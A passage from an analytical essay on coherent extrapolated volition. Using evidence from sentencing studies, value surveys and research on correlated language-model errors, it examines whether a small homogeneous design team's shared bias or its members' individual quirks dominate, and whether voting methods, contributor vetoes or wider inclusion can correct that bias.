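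| Choosing the best-looking future | The winner's rating is too high on average if the estimates are unbiased and uncertain | How large the shared errors about possible futures are |
| Tipping points | Small differences in starting values can decide the outcome | That human reflection has tipping points or more than one endpoint |

Some of the conjectures can be tested, at least over what Yudkowsky calls short distances, where a person would readily agree with their extrapolated volition once someone explained it. Researchers could tell real engineers how much foreign aid gets stolen and see how much their answers change, or give two groups the same arguments in different orders. Medium distances, where people would need long education before they agreed, would take years to test. At long distances, people would find their own extrapolated volition incomprehensible, so they couldn't tell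 us whether the AI got it right.

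## Which kind of error dominates in a small, homogeneous group?

Researchers have measured how much people disagree today, including people who share a profession or a country. We can use these measurements to estimate roughly how strongly the errors of like-minded people correlate, and then use the crossover formula to work out which kind of error is probably larger in a group of a given size. Nobody can yet measure what extrapolation would do to a group's errors, so we have to assume that it would change both kinds about equally.

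### Crossover size at different correlations

As derived earlier, if members' errors have correlation ρ, shared bias contributes more than idiosyncrasy to the expected squared error of their average once the group has more than (1−ρ)/ρ members. The table gives this crossover size and the percentage of the expected squared error that comes from shared bias at several group sizes. It covers only bias specific to the group, because ρ doesn't reflect bias that every group has.

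| Error correlation ρ | Crossover size | 1 person | 5 members | 20 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | 2% | 9% | 29% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10% | 36% | 69% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 30% | 68% | 90% | 96% |

In a team of 20, idiosyncrasy is the larger error at a correlation of 0.02, and shared bias is the larger one at 0.1.

Making a group more homogeneous lowers the crossover size because it raises the expected squared group bias and reduces the variance of members' idiosyncrasies. Suppose people's answers to some question have a variance of 100, of which 10 comes from differences between countries. A team recruited at random within one country then has an expected squared group bias of 10 and an idiosyncratic variance of 90, so its crossover size is 90/10 = 9. If the members also share a profession, an education and a political outlook, and these account for another 20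 of the 100, the expected squared group bias rises to 30 and the idiosyncratic variance falls to 70, which lowers the crossover size to 70/30, or about 2.3.

### When one member has most of the influence

These figures assume everyone counts equally. Suppose instead that in a team of 20, the founder's values get half the total weight and the other 19 members share the rest equally.

We can measure how well the idiosyncrasies cancel by squaring each person's weight and adding the squares. The founder contributes 0.25 and the other 19 together contribute about 0.013, for a total of 0.263. The reciprocal, 3.8, is the number of equally influential people whose idiosyncrasies would average out just as well. Hiring more people barely helps, because the founder still contributes 0.25 however many colleagues share the other half of the weight, which keeps the number below 4.

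Unequal influence therefore makes idiosyncrasy more important than the size of the team suggests. If ρ = 0.1 and the variance is 100, as before, the team of 20 with equal weights has an expected squared error of 14.5, of which 10 comes from group bias. With the founder in charge, group bias still contributes 10, but the founder's quirks raise the total to 33.7, so idiosyncrasy is now the larger part.

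A founder can also shape the team by choosing who joins it. If she hires people who share her unusual opinions, those opinions become group bias, and giving everyone an equal vote won't dilute them.

### Judges sentencing the same offender

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) tested whether idiosyncrasies are small among people who have the same training and apply the same law, in this case US federal judges. Interviewers visited 264 judges in late 1979 and gave each of them the same 16 short descriptions of hypothetical bank robberies and frauds. The cases varied in seven respects, such as the offender's age and criminal record. The judges chose the sentence that each offender should actually serve. The main analysis covers 208 of the judges.

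Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) report in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'* that the prison terms two randomly chosen judges gave for the same case differed by more than 3.5 years on average. The average term was seven years. They define noise as the variability of errors, so it corresponds to random idiosyncrasy here. According to a University of Chicago podcast about their book, the judges unanimously agreed to impose a prison term in only three of the 16 cases.

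Clancy and colleagues divided the variance in prison terms into three parts. Differences between the cases accounted for 45%, and differences in the judges' overall severity for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, mostly judges reacting differently to the same feature of a case. For example, judges disagreed about how much less prison time a fraudster deserves than a bank robber. Kahneman and his co-authors say such differing patterns of judgment are usually the largest source of noise, although they are less obvious than the contrast between a harsh judge and a lenient one.

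The variances imply that judges' sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of roughly four years, so a panel of five judges picked at random would typically miss the average of the whole profession by almost two years. A fairly modest shared bias could matter more. The crossover size would be 16 if federal judges as a body were one year too harsh, and four if they were two years too harsh. If they were four years too harsh, shared bias would be as large a problem as idiosyncrasy even for a single judge. The study contains no correct sentences to compare the judges with, so we can't tell from it which of these is closest.

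Clancy and colleagues stress that the judges' disagreement about sentences was partly systematic, because it followed their values and where they worked. In a subsample of 116 judges, such factors accounted for about 40% of the variance in average prison terms. Southern judges and judges who put more weight on keeping offenders off the streets gave longer sentences, while liberal judges gave shorter ones. These differences partly cancel on a panel drawn from the whole country, but a panel of Southern conservatives who all want to keep offenders off the streets would share a bias toward longer sentences.

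These figures give a rough estimate of ρ for such a like-minded panel. General severity accounts for 21 of the 55 percentage points of variance that don't come from the case, and shared values and region account for about 40% of that 21, or a little over 8. Dividing 8 by 55 gives a ρ of about 0.15, which corresponds to a crossover size between five and six. The estimate could be too high, because the researchers chose the factors that best fitted their data, which tends to overstate how much those factors explain. It could also be too low, because like-minded judges probably share some of their reactions to particular kinds of case as well as their general severity.

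A more basic worry is that judges might not think very hard about a short hypothetical case. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, by Anderson, Kling and Stith, avoided this problem by studying real sentences. It found that two typical federal judges with comparable caseloads in 1986–87 differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in the average sentence they gave. In the interviews, two judges' averages over the 16 cases differed by roughly 40%, going by the reported variances, so the interviews may have exaggerated how much judges differ in overall severity. The real caseloads don't show how much judges would disagree about a single case, because disagreements about particular cases largely cancel over a whole caseload.

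*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) examines a setting with identical cases and high stakes. Early-career judges in Poland take an exam that affects their careers, spending up to six and a half hours on a detailed case file. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, reports that several hundred of them sentenced the same offender. Of these, 54% chose a suspended prison term, 30% community service, 9% an unsuspended prison term and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would therefore have chosen different types of sentence about 60% of the time. Those who agreed on the type often disagreed on severity, and the fines differed by orders of magnitude.

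These candidates were at the same career stage in the same country, and all were trying to impress the same sort of examiner, so idiosyncrasy seems to survive a great deal of shared training. A design team may also be less uniform than its members think. When Kahneman and colleagues asked 48 underwriters at one insurance company to price the same risks, two underwriters typically differed by 55% of their average premium. The company's executives had expected about 10%.

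However, not all of this disagreement is about values. Kahneman and his co-authors list mood, fatigue and the weather among the causes of noise in sentencing. A person who knew more and reasoned better would presumably not want an offender to spend an extra month in prison because it was raining. If extrapolation removes such influences and leaves everything else alone, the idiosyncrasies shrink and shared bias makes up more of the remaining error.

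### How much of the variance in values lies between countries?

Sentencing depends on law, habit and guesses about what an offender will do next, as well as on values, so surveys of personal values come closer to what an AI would extrapolate. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three data sets to measure how much people's priorities depend on their country. One covered nearly 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two used representative samples, one of about 42,000 people in 19 European countries and one of 85,000 people in 62 countries. Each data set measured values differently.

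The researchers found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and rejected strong claims that culture determines people's values. On average, a little over 10% of the variance in self-reported values lay between countries, and the rest lay between people in the same country.

If we treat each country as a group, this percentage is the correlation between two compatriots' deviations from the average of all countries. So if the standard is what humanity thinks, people who share only their country have a ρ of a little over 0.1 and a crossover size of about eight. That crossover size is surprisingly small, given that the percentage seems to show that countries matter little.

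There are two reasons to think ρ would be higher for a design team. First, the designers have more in common than their country. Second, people misread survey questions or would answer differently the next day, which adds noise to the variance within countries. If this noise made up 30 of the 90 points within countries, an extrapolation that removed it would leave 10 points between countries and 60 within them, which gives a ρ of 0.14 and a crossover size of six.

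The 10% figure is an average across values. Country mattered more for conformity, tradition and security than for concern for others or independence. Fischer and Schwartz thought only conformity values looked like a good measure of a shared culture. People nearly everywhere considered autonomy, relationships and competence important. A team from one country might therefore share a substantial bias about how much people should defer to custom, but hardly any about whether kindness matters.

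But the agreement about kindness is abstract. Ana and a farmer on another continent could both rate helping people as very important while she thinks mainly of strangers and he thinks mainly of his relatives. The disputed question for our five designers was how much to give to strangers, so a survey in which everyone endorses helping people wouldn't reveal the group bias in the designers' answers.

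### Are educated Westerners outliers?

Because ρ describes a randomly chosen group, it understates the bias of an unusual one. When ρ = 0.1, the crossover size is 9 for a typical group. If a group's bias is twice the standard deviation of group biases, its squared bias is four times as large as the typical group's, and the crossover size drops to just over two.

*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) provides the best-known evidence that educated Westerners are unusual, and it introduced the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Psychologists have mostly studied such people. In a sample of leading journals from 2003 to 2007, 96% of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population.

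Henrich and colleagues reviewed studies that compared populations on fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and visual perception, among other areas, and found that WEIRD subjects were often at the extreme end. They compared industrialised societies with small-scale ones, Western industrialised societies with non-Western ones, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. A team of American computer scientists would belong to the first group in all four comparisons.

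This is a good reason not to treat such a team as a random draw from the world's groups, but it isn't direct evidence about the team's values. Henrich and colleagues reviewed traits that researchers had assumed to be universal, and they left out personal values because researchers already expected those to vary. They also expected a complete inventory of human psychology to show many similarities across populations.

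Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, questioned part of the evidence on fairness, much of which comes from economic games where people divide real money under fixed rules. They agreed that psychologists recruit from too few cultures, but suggested that people from different societies may behave differently in these games because they interpret the situation differently. Two players with the same values could divide the money differently if one takes the game for a test of generosity and the other takes it for a business deal.

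Some apparent group bias in values may be a difference in beliefs about the situation. If so, an AI could correct it by giving everyone the same accurate description. But a group's habit of seeing dealings with strangers as business might instead be part of its values, and we can't tell which from how much money people hand over.

To estimate ρ for AI developers, we would need to ask them and a representative sample of the public the same questions about values. If developers' average answer were 10 points away from the public's, and individual developers' answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the crossover size would be four. Asking whether AI will benefit society would mostly measure a forecast, and developers might differ from the public on it because they know more or because their jobs depend on AI. Asking how to weigh the interests of foreigners against those of compatriots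 would measure values much more directly. Even then, the survey would measure how far developers are from today's public, whose views might change on reflection.

### Language models as near-identical members

Language models can show what happens when a group's members are much more alike than any group of people. Researchers can ask them thousands of questions with known answers and measure the correlation between errors directly. Fortuna and Bertalanič did this with numerical estimates and found that 30 answers from one model were worth only about 1.1 independent ones.

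Answers from different models still share much of their error. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the errors of two such answers correlated at 0.591, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. The crossover size is 0.7, so the shared error is the larger problem even for a single answer. All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

The researchers then had teams of five copies of one model debate, with each copy revising its answer after seeing the others'. After two rounds, disagreement within the teams had fallen by 93%, while the variance of the error that the members shared had changed by less than 1%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

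*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found similar correlations on multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Two models from the same developer, one of which probably builds on the other, matched 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

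More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors in this study, which used three data sets with 349, 71 and 20 models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that more capable models tend to share more of their errors. So improving every member of a group may not make their remaining mistakes more independent. Similarly, if good education removes people's individual blunders, the mistakes that remain may mostly be shared ones from their textbooks.

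*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The majority could have done worse than the best model even if the errors were independent, because weaker voters can outvote a stronger one. But a majority of 15 independent voters who were each right 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time, so correlated errors are the more likely explanation unless most of the models were quite poor.

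These correlations are only an analogy for a group of designers. We estimated a correlation of about 0.15 for like-minded judges, far below 0.591. The models also answered factual questions, so researchers can use an answer key to tell whether models agree because they are right or because they are making the same mistake. If all five designers gave the same answer about what people owe to strangers, we would have no key to check it against.

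Even for models, we can't tell from the correlation alone what causes it. Fortuna and Bertalanič mention training on similar text, properties of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible explanations, but they found that mistakes in the key weren't the main one. For people and values there would be at least as many possible explanations, including that the shared answer is correct.

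### Disagreement is not error

All the human data in this section measures disagreement. Disagreement measures error only to the extent that the average opinion is correct, which we can't determine from this data. If every federal judge had given each offender three more years in prison, the average would have risen from seven years to ten, but the variances and the percentages calculated from them would have stayed the same. Likewise, when people in 67 countries agree that something matters, they could all be right or they could share a human-wide bias.

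The effect depends on the size of that bias. The next table shows the crossover size for several correlations when a human-wide bias is present. The bias is given in standard deviations of individual answers, so if answers typically differ from the average by 10 points, a bias of "half" is 5 points.

| Error correlation ρ | No human-wide bias | A quarter | Half | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | 12 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
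| 0.1 | 9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Without human-wide bias, the crossover size is 49 or about two, depending on the correlation. With a human-wide bias of half a standard deviation, the correlation hardly matters, because shared bias dominates in any group of four or more.

Which column applies therefore depends on the standard. If the standard is humanity's own extrapolated volition, the first column applies. Someone who believes in a moral truth independent of what people want doesn't know which column to use. If they think people in the days of slavery were badly and almost unanimously wrong, and that we may be making equally large mistakes, they should probably look toward the right of the table.

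### One person, a handful and several dozen

We can also use the formula to find how large shared bias must be to outweigh idiosyncrasy in a group of a given size. In the next table, typical idiosyncrasy means the standard deviation σ. The correlation threshold assumes no human-wide bias, while the threshold for the size of the bias includes every kind of shared bias.

| Size of the group | Shared bias is larger if ρ is above | Or if the bias is larger than |
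|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 × typical idiosyncrasy |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.45 × typical idiosyncrasy |
| 40 | 0.024 | 0.16 × typical idiosyncrasy |

For one person, idiosyncrasy is probably the larger error. The estimates for people were a little over 0.1 for compatriots and about 0.15 for like-minded judges, both well below 0.5. Shared bias may well be larger on some moral questions, but only if one accepts a standard by which nearly everybody can be wrong.

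Either kind of error could dominate among a handful of people. Five compatriots with little else in common would still have more idiosyncrasy than group bias, and five like-minded ones would be close to the threshold where the two are equal. Anything that makes the team more unusual than a typical group, or any substantial human-wide bias, would make shared bias dominate. The available estimates are rough and close to the threshold, so it would be unwise to ignore either kind of error in a team of this size.

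For several dozen like-minded people, shared bias is very likely the larger error. In a group of 40, idiosyncrasy could be larger only if the correlation ρ were below about 0.024, and sharing a country alone seems to produce a correlation several times as high. This conclusion holds on either of the standards that allow group bias, and human-wide bias strengthens it. The main exception is a group whose members have very unequal influence. If one of the 40 has half of the weight, the group's idiosyncrasies average out only as well as those of about four equally weighted people, so the answer for a handful of people applies.

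## Can a group find its shared bias from the inside?

When 40 like-minded people give similar answers, they may all be right or all be making the same mistake. In a group of that size, shared bias is probably a larger source of error than random idiosyncrasy, so it would help if the members could detect it without recruiting anyone new.

### Why agreement can't reveal the bias

Each member's answer is θ + B + e, where θ is the standard (the correct answer), B is the shared bias and e is the member's idiosyncrasy. Averaging many answers removes the idiosyncrasies and leaves θ + B, which is 10% for people like the designers. That 10% could come from a correct answer of 20% with a shared bias of −10 points, 10% with no bias, or 5% with a bias of +5 points. All three cases produce the same distribution of answers, so no calculation on the answers can tell them apart. Asking about other topics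 doesn't help, because every new question has its own unknown correct answer.

A larger group only estimates the sum of the correct answer and the shared bias, B, more precisely. Pollsters usually express their certainty as a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96σ/√n on either side of the average. If there is no shared bias, 95% of such intervals contain the correct answer. The table shows what happens when B = 3 and σ = 10.

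| Members | Usual margin | How often the interval contains the standard | Margin that allows for shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±6.2 | 84% | ±8.5 |
| 100 | ±2.0 | 15% | ±6.2 |
| 1,000 | ±0.6 | almost never | ±5.9 |

As the group grows, the interval shrinks around a value that is 3 points too high, and with about 43 members it is as likely to miss the standard as to contain it. The average of 1,000 people is still closer to the standard than the average of ten usually is. But the interval for 1,000 people extends only 0.6 points either side of an average that is off by about 3 points. Some very large surveys have gone wrong in this way, reporting small margins of error around inaccurate estimates. Discussion that pulls members toward each other narrows the interval further.

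A group could widen its margin to allow for shared bias. If it thinks the bias could go either way and is typically about 3 points, it should use a variance of 9 + σ²/n instead of σ²/n, which gives the margins in the last column. That margin never falls below 5.9, however many people answer. But the group has to get the 3-point figure from elsewhere, because its own answers contain no information about the size of the bias.

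### Checking facts

A group can sometimes get information from outside its members' answers without adding new members. Yudkowsky's Fred can open the box, and the designers can look up how much officials steal from foreign aid. This can remove a bias even if nobody suspected it or knew its direction.

However, people have to doubt a belief before they check it, and designers who have read the same books will probably doubt the same things. Some people also refuse to check. Yudkowsky describes Fred, who believes a diamond is in box A. Fred won't consider that it might be in box B or discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but he would still be indignant to find box A empty. An AI that extrapolates the designers' values could correct beliefs they never thought to question.

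Checking facts doesn't show how much bias remains. After correcting the rumour about corrupt officials, the designers would know that 6 points had depended on it, but not that they were still 3 points short.

### Asking the same people again

A group could also ask each member for a second opinion. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, divide a person's error into random and systematic parts. They assume that someone who answers the same question again draws on roughly the same knowledge, so only the random part changes. To change the systematic part, the person has to reason from different premises.

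In one study, 101 students in Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half of them then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and make a second estimate. The others just estimated again. Averaging each student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% in the first group and by 0.3% in the second. Averaging a student's first estimate with that of a random other student reduced the error by 7.1%, although the difference between 7.1% and 4.1% could have been due to chance.

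In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis reanalysed the data and found no advantage for different premises. Students who simply answered again repeated their first date 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those who had to reconsider. The original analysis took each student's median improvement over the 40 questions and counted every repeated date as an improvement of zero. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By this measure, error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 to about 126.

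Herzog and Hertwig defended their measure in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013). They argued that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real psychological fact, so there is no need to exclude it. But they accepted that the advantage depends on the measure. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reconsidering one's premises helps more than answering twice.

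Even if it does, the second answer has to move in the right direction. The designers' average is 11% and the standard is 20%, so averaging in a second answer helps if that answer is between 11% and 47%. That leaves a lot of room to overshoot, but any answer below 11% makes the result worse. The designers can't tell which direction is right, and they can't look up the answer as they could a date.

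Like-minded people will probably also think of the same reasons why they might be wrong. Another technique that Herzog and Hertwig mention might help more. They found similar gains when people forecast the 2007 Swiss election twice, once from their own perspective and once from that of someone unlike them. A designer could try to answer as a farmer would, but could draw only on what the designer already knows about farmers.

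### Correcting a bias whose direction is known

Members who know which way they err can adjust their average. If it is 10 points too low, raising it by any amount less than 20 points brings it closer to the standard, so getting the direction right is more important than getting the size right.

The art market provides an example of such a bias. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to judge the prices of 90 twentieth-century works. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so each professional had a sensible reason to guess low, but they all had the same reason and the vote counted it once per person. The bias disappeared when a verdict of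 "expensive" required only about a quarter of the votes instead of half.

The researchers knew the prices, so they could see that the professionals guessed too low. There is no comparable list of correct answers to moral questions, but a group's self-interest may suggest the direction of its bias. Comfortably-off people who decide how much people like them should give have an obvious motive to choose a low figure. The designers could raise their answer to correct for this, but they would be guessing where the standard lies, and they might overshoot if they had already allowed for their self-interest.

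### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues did not choose the lower threshold for art prices themselves. It resulted from a voting method that also uses members' predictions of each other's votes. Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. The method has four steps:

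1. Everyone votes yes or no.
2. Everyone predicts what percentage of the group will vote yes.
3. Somebody averages the predictions.
4. The group adopts whichever answer got more votes than predicted.

People who vote yes, thinking Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, expect nearly everybody to agree with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg vote no but expect to be in the minority, because they know why others will get it wrong. The average prediction for the yes vote is therefore very high, and the actual yes vote is lower than that. "No" loses the vote but is more popular than predicted, so the method selects it.

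To see why this should work in general, imagine perfectly rational voters who know that 95% would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% would if it weren't, but who don't know whether it is. Because they are unsure, each will predict a yes vote somewhere between 67% and 95%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual figure is 67%, which is below everyone's prediction.

The same reasoning applies whenever the correct answer gets a larger share of the votes, a, than the share it would get if it were wrong, c. A voter who gives probability q to the answer being correct predicts that its share will be qa + (1−q)c, which is less than a unless q is 1. If some voters are unsure, the average prediction for the correct answer is therefore too low.

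Prelec and colleagues also show that votes and confidence levels would not be enough. They constructed a second case, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), in which rational voters vote the same way and are just as confident as in the first.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
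| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two cases. The researchers prove more generally that any pattern of votes and confidence levels is compatible with any answer being correct, even with infinitely many ideal voters. Predictions can help because, unlike votes, they contain what members know about how opinion would differ if the truth were different.

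In tests with 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The questions about capitals suited it particularly well because each asked whether a state's largest city was its capital. Uninformed people easily assume that it is, and informed people can predict that mistake.

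The method fails if no member has the missing insight. If nobody in the group had heard of Harrisburg, the same share would vote yes whether or not Philadelphia was the capital. Everyone would predict that share, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular except by chance. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. Similarly, if every ancient Greek on an AI project admired glorious deaths in battle and expected all the others to agree, the predictions would match the vote exactly.

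A dissenting vote doesn't guarantee insight either. Only Emil votes yes on whether people should give at least 15%. If his four colleagues expect no yes votes and he expects only his own, the average prediction for yes is 4% and the actual share is 20%, so the method correctly selects yes. But only Ana votes no on whether people should give at least 5%. If her colleagues expect unanimity and she expects to be alone, "no" also gets 20% against a predicted 4%, so the method wrongly selects no. The ideal voters in the proof would have foreseen how often people like Ana turn up. Real colleagues might not, and then the method can't distinguish an eccentric from someone who has noticed what the others missed.

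Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for judgments that nobody can verify, such as artistic merit or historical disputes. Moral questions seem to be of this kind, but the tests of the method all used questions with known answers. For a design team, a surprisingly popular answer would be a good reason to listen to the dissenter's arguments before deciding.

### Would the designers choose to include everyone?

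Another proposal is to start with the designers and let their extrapolated volitions decide whether to include everyone else. Cousin_it suggested this for a single designer who cares about other people. Arbital reaches the same argument through a discussion of animals.

Arbital leaves other mammals out of the extrapolation base partly because people's extrapolated volitions can still bring them in later, whereas including them from the start could make a mistake permanent. Someone can also care about animals' welfare without wanting to carry out animals' extrapolated wishes, which might be very strange. Arbital then points out that the designers could make the same argument for leaving out the rest of humanity. If extrapolating everyone is a good idea, the designers' own extrapolated volitions will lead to that, and if it isn't, other people's volitions might contain "some spectacular horror"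 that the designers would have been right to keep out.

Arbital's main reply is political. Unlike other mammals, people may sponsor the project and may get angry about being left out. This is a reason to include people from the start, but it doesn't show that the designers' volitions would choose wrongly.

The possibility of shared bias gives a reason to doubt the designers' choice of whom to include. Whether they include a farmer on another continent depends on how much they care about what he wants. If they care too little about distant strangers, the same error that makes them give too little will make them too willing to leave him out. Their answer to "should we include everyone?" is again the standard plus their shared bias. If they say no after extrapolation, an observer can't tell whether they have found a good reason or kept an old prejudice.

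Yudkowsky makes a related point when a questioner suggests that a rare group with unusually good values might be a better guide than humanity. He replies that the AI would have to start from somebody's present judgment of what counts as wise, because "your volition cannot reach down like a skyhook and lift up the extrapolation". He adds that if our best people are not good enough, we would have to extrapolate them further, and if extrapolation can improve them that much, we might as well extrapolate everyone.

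The designers' argument can still succeed if their bias affects some values and not others. A person can be stingy toward strangers and still firmly believe that everybody should have a say in the future. Designers like this would choose the wide base, which could then correct their stinginess. The argument could also succeed if extrapolation removed the bias before they had to choose. Anyone who holds that a group's own informed volition is the standard would mean that whatever the designers chose was right for them. But anyone who accepts a standard outside the group needs some evidence that the designers' views about whom to include are better than their other views.

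Starting with everyone doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because humanity's volition could also change who is included. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of people formed one coherent bloc, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Whoever starts the process brings their shared errors to the decision about who takes part.

### Advice for extremist programmers

Yudkowsky's story about cautious al-Qaeda programmers is a way to test a rule like the designers'. The programmers keep all of their movement's morals, including the subordination of women, but fear ruining the future of Islam. One of them asks the others to imagine that an atheistic American Jew is writing a superintelligence, and to consider what they could advise him to do so that even he wouldn't ruin everything.

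A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and follow it. Another objects that such a man would never take that advice. They need advice general enough to rescue someone from fundamental errors he doesn't know he is making, and the best argument for persuading him is that he would want them to follow it too. They settle for including the whole world because they couldn't get him to include only Islam. Since only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also want him to extrapolate quite far, in the hope that everyone would eventually accept Islam.

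Suppose the extremists use the designers' argument. They say they will extrapolate only their own volitions, and that if women and unbelievers ought to have a say, the result will give them one. Hardly anyone outside the movement would accept this. The designers would object that the extremists' low opinion of women and unbelievers might survive extrapolation and determine whether those groups get a say. Outsiders can make the same objection to the designers. To answer it, the designers would have to show that their own values are better, but the extremists also believe their own values are better.

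The thought experiment exposes rules that work only for groups with good values. It doesn't reveal what a group's bias is or how large it is, and it can't expose an error that both sides share, such as a human-wide bias. Yudkowsky also wrote the extremists' lines himself, so, like the designer who imagines a farmer, he could give his opponents only the objections he could think of. Real opponents might have rejected extrapolation altogether.

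### The contributor check

Arbital's veto for the project's contributors is a compromise for designers who are afraid of what everyone else might want. The procedure has several stages:

1. The AI works out humanity's CEV as though nobody were going to check it.
2. It extrapolates the project's contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed, and they approve or reject the result. They can't amend it.
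3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on this second version. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors cannot run their own CEV. They can only choose among two versions of humanity's CEV and a shutdown. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule that programmers may have an off switch but not a steering wheel. He would allow them at most three tries at defining what humanity wants, which gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Arbital's three possible outcomes give the contributors the same amount.

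A biased group with a veto can still approve wrong results and reject correct ones. Suppose the correct answer is 20%, but the five designers average 11% and approve any result within 8 points of their average. They would approve 3% and reject 20%.

| Humanity's result | Actual error | Distance from the designers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16 | 7 | Approved |
| 15% | 5 | 4 | Approved |
| 20% | 0 | 9 | Rejected |
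| 90% | 70 | 79 | Rejected |

The group stops the disastrous 90% result, but it also rejects the correct answer and approves 4%, which is 16 points too low, because that answer errs in the same direction as the group does. If the group tolerated a difference of 20 points instead of 8, it would accept the correct answer and still stop the disaster, but it would also still approve 4%. A veto is therefore better at catching disasters than moderate errors, and works best when the group is very tolerant. Arbital seems to intend this, since contributors are supposed to judge whether a result is too horrible to allow, not whether they might get something they like better.

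But horror at an outcome is not a reliable sign that something went wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at the result, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky thinks something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify us, because values will have improved. He asks whether people from the past should have a veto at all, though he considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the outcome and answers yes or no. In the contributor check, extrapolated contributors judge the outcome. They may be harder to shock than living ones, but they will still reject a good future if it conflicts with a bias that extrapolation didn't remove.

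Weighting votes by contribution also brings back random idiosyncrasy, because a major funder's quirks could decide the verdict.

The check is weakest against errors that the contributors share with everyone else. It can stop the "selfish bastards" from enslaving artificial people only because the contributors object. If the contributors also accepted slavery, they would approve the result at the first vote.

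## Does a larger base remove either kind of error?

A group that can't find its own shared bias can bring in other people. If the five designers hire 95 more engineers like themselves, the newcomers dilute everyone's quirks, including Emil's helpful one, but leave the 5-point group bias unchanged. If the designers instead bring in nurses, farmers and fishermen from other countries, the groups' biases can partly cancel because different groups lean in different directions. Neither kind of recruit removes a bias that all living people share.

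### More people or more kinds of people

Suppose a base consists of k groups with m people in each. The groups' biases vary with variance τ². Averaging k independent group biases divides that variance by k, and averaging the idiosyncrasies of all km people divides σ² by km. Human-wide bias, H, is the same for everyone, so it stays as it is. This gives

expected squared error = H² + τ²/k + σ²/(km)

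With k = 1, this is the earlier formula for a single team chosen by lottery. The table uses σ = 10, τ = 3 and a human-wide bias of 2.

| Base | Human-wide bias | Group bias | Idiosyncrasy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people from one group | 4 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| 1,000 people from that group | 4 | 9 | 0.1 | 13.1 |
| Ten groups of ten | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 100 groups of one | 4 | 0.09 | 1 | 5.1 |
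| Unlimited groups | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Recruiting 900 more people from the same group reduces the error by 0.9, while replacing 90 of the original 100 with people from nine other groups reduces it by 8.1. Adding more groups cannot reduce the error below 4.

The formula assumes that the group biases are independent and average zero, and that every group has equal weight. The biases of real groups may not be independent, since the groups trade, read each other's books and send students to the same universities. If the biases of the ten groups correlate at 0.3, group bias contributes 3.3 instead of 0.9.

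Group biases average zero across all of humanity by definition, because any leaning that remains on average counts as human-wide, but they don't have to average zero across the groups in a particular base. Engineers from ten countries form ten groups, for example, but may share a leaning that comes from being engineers. If that leaning is 2 points in the same direction as the human-wide bias, the part of the error that never shrinks rises from 4 to 16.

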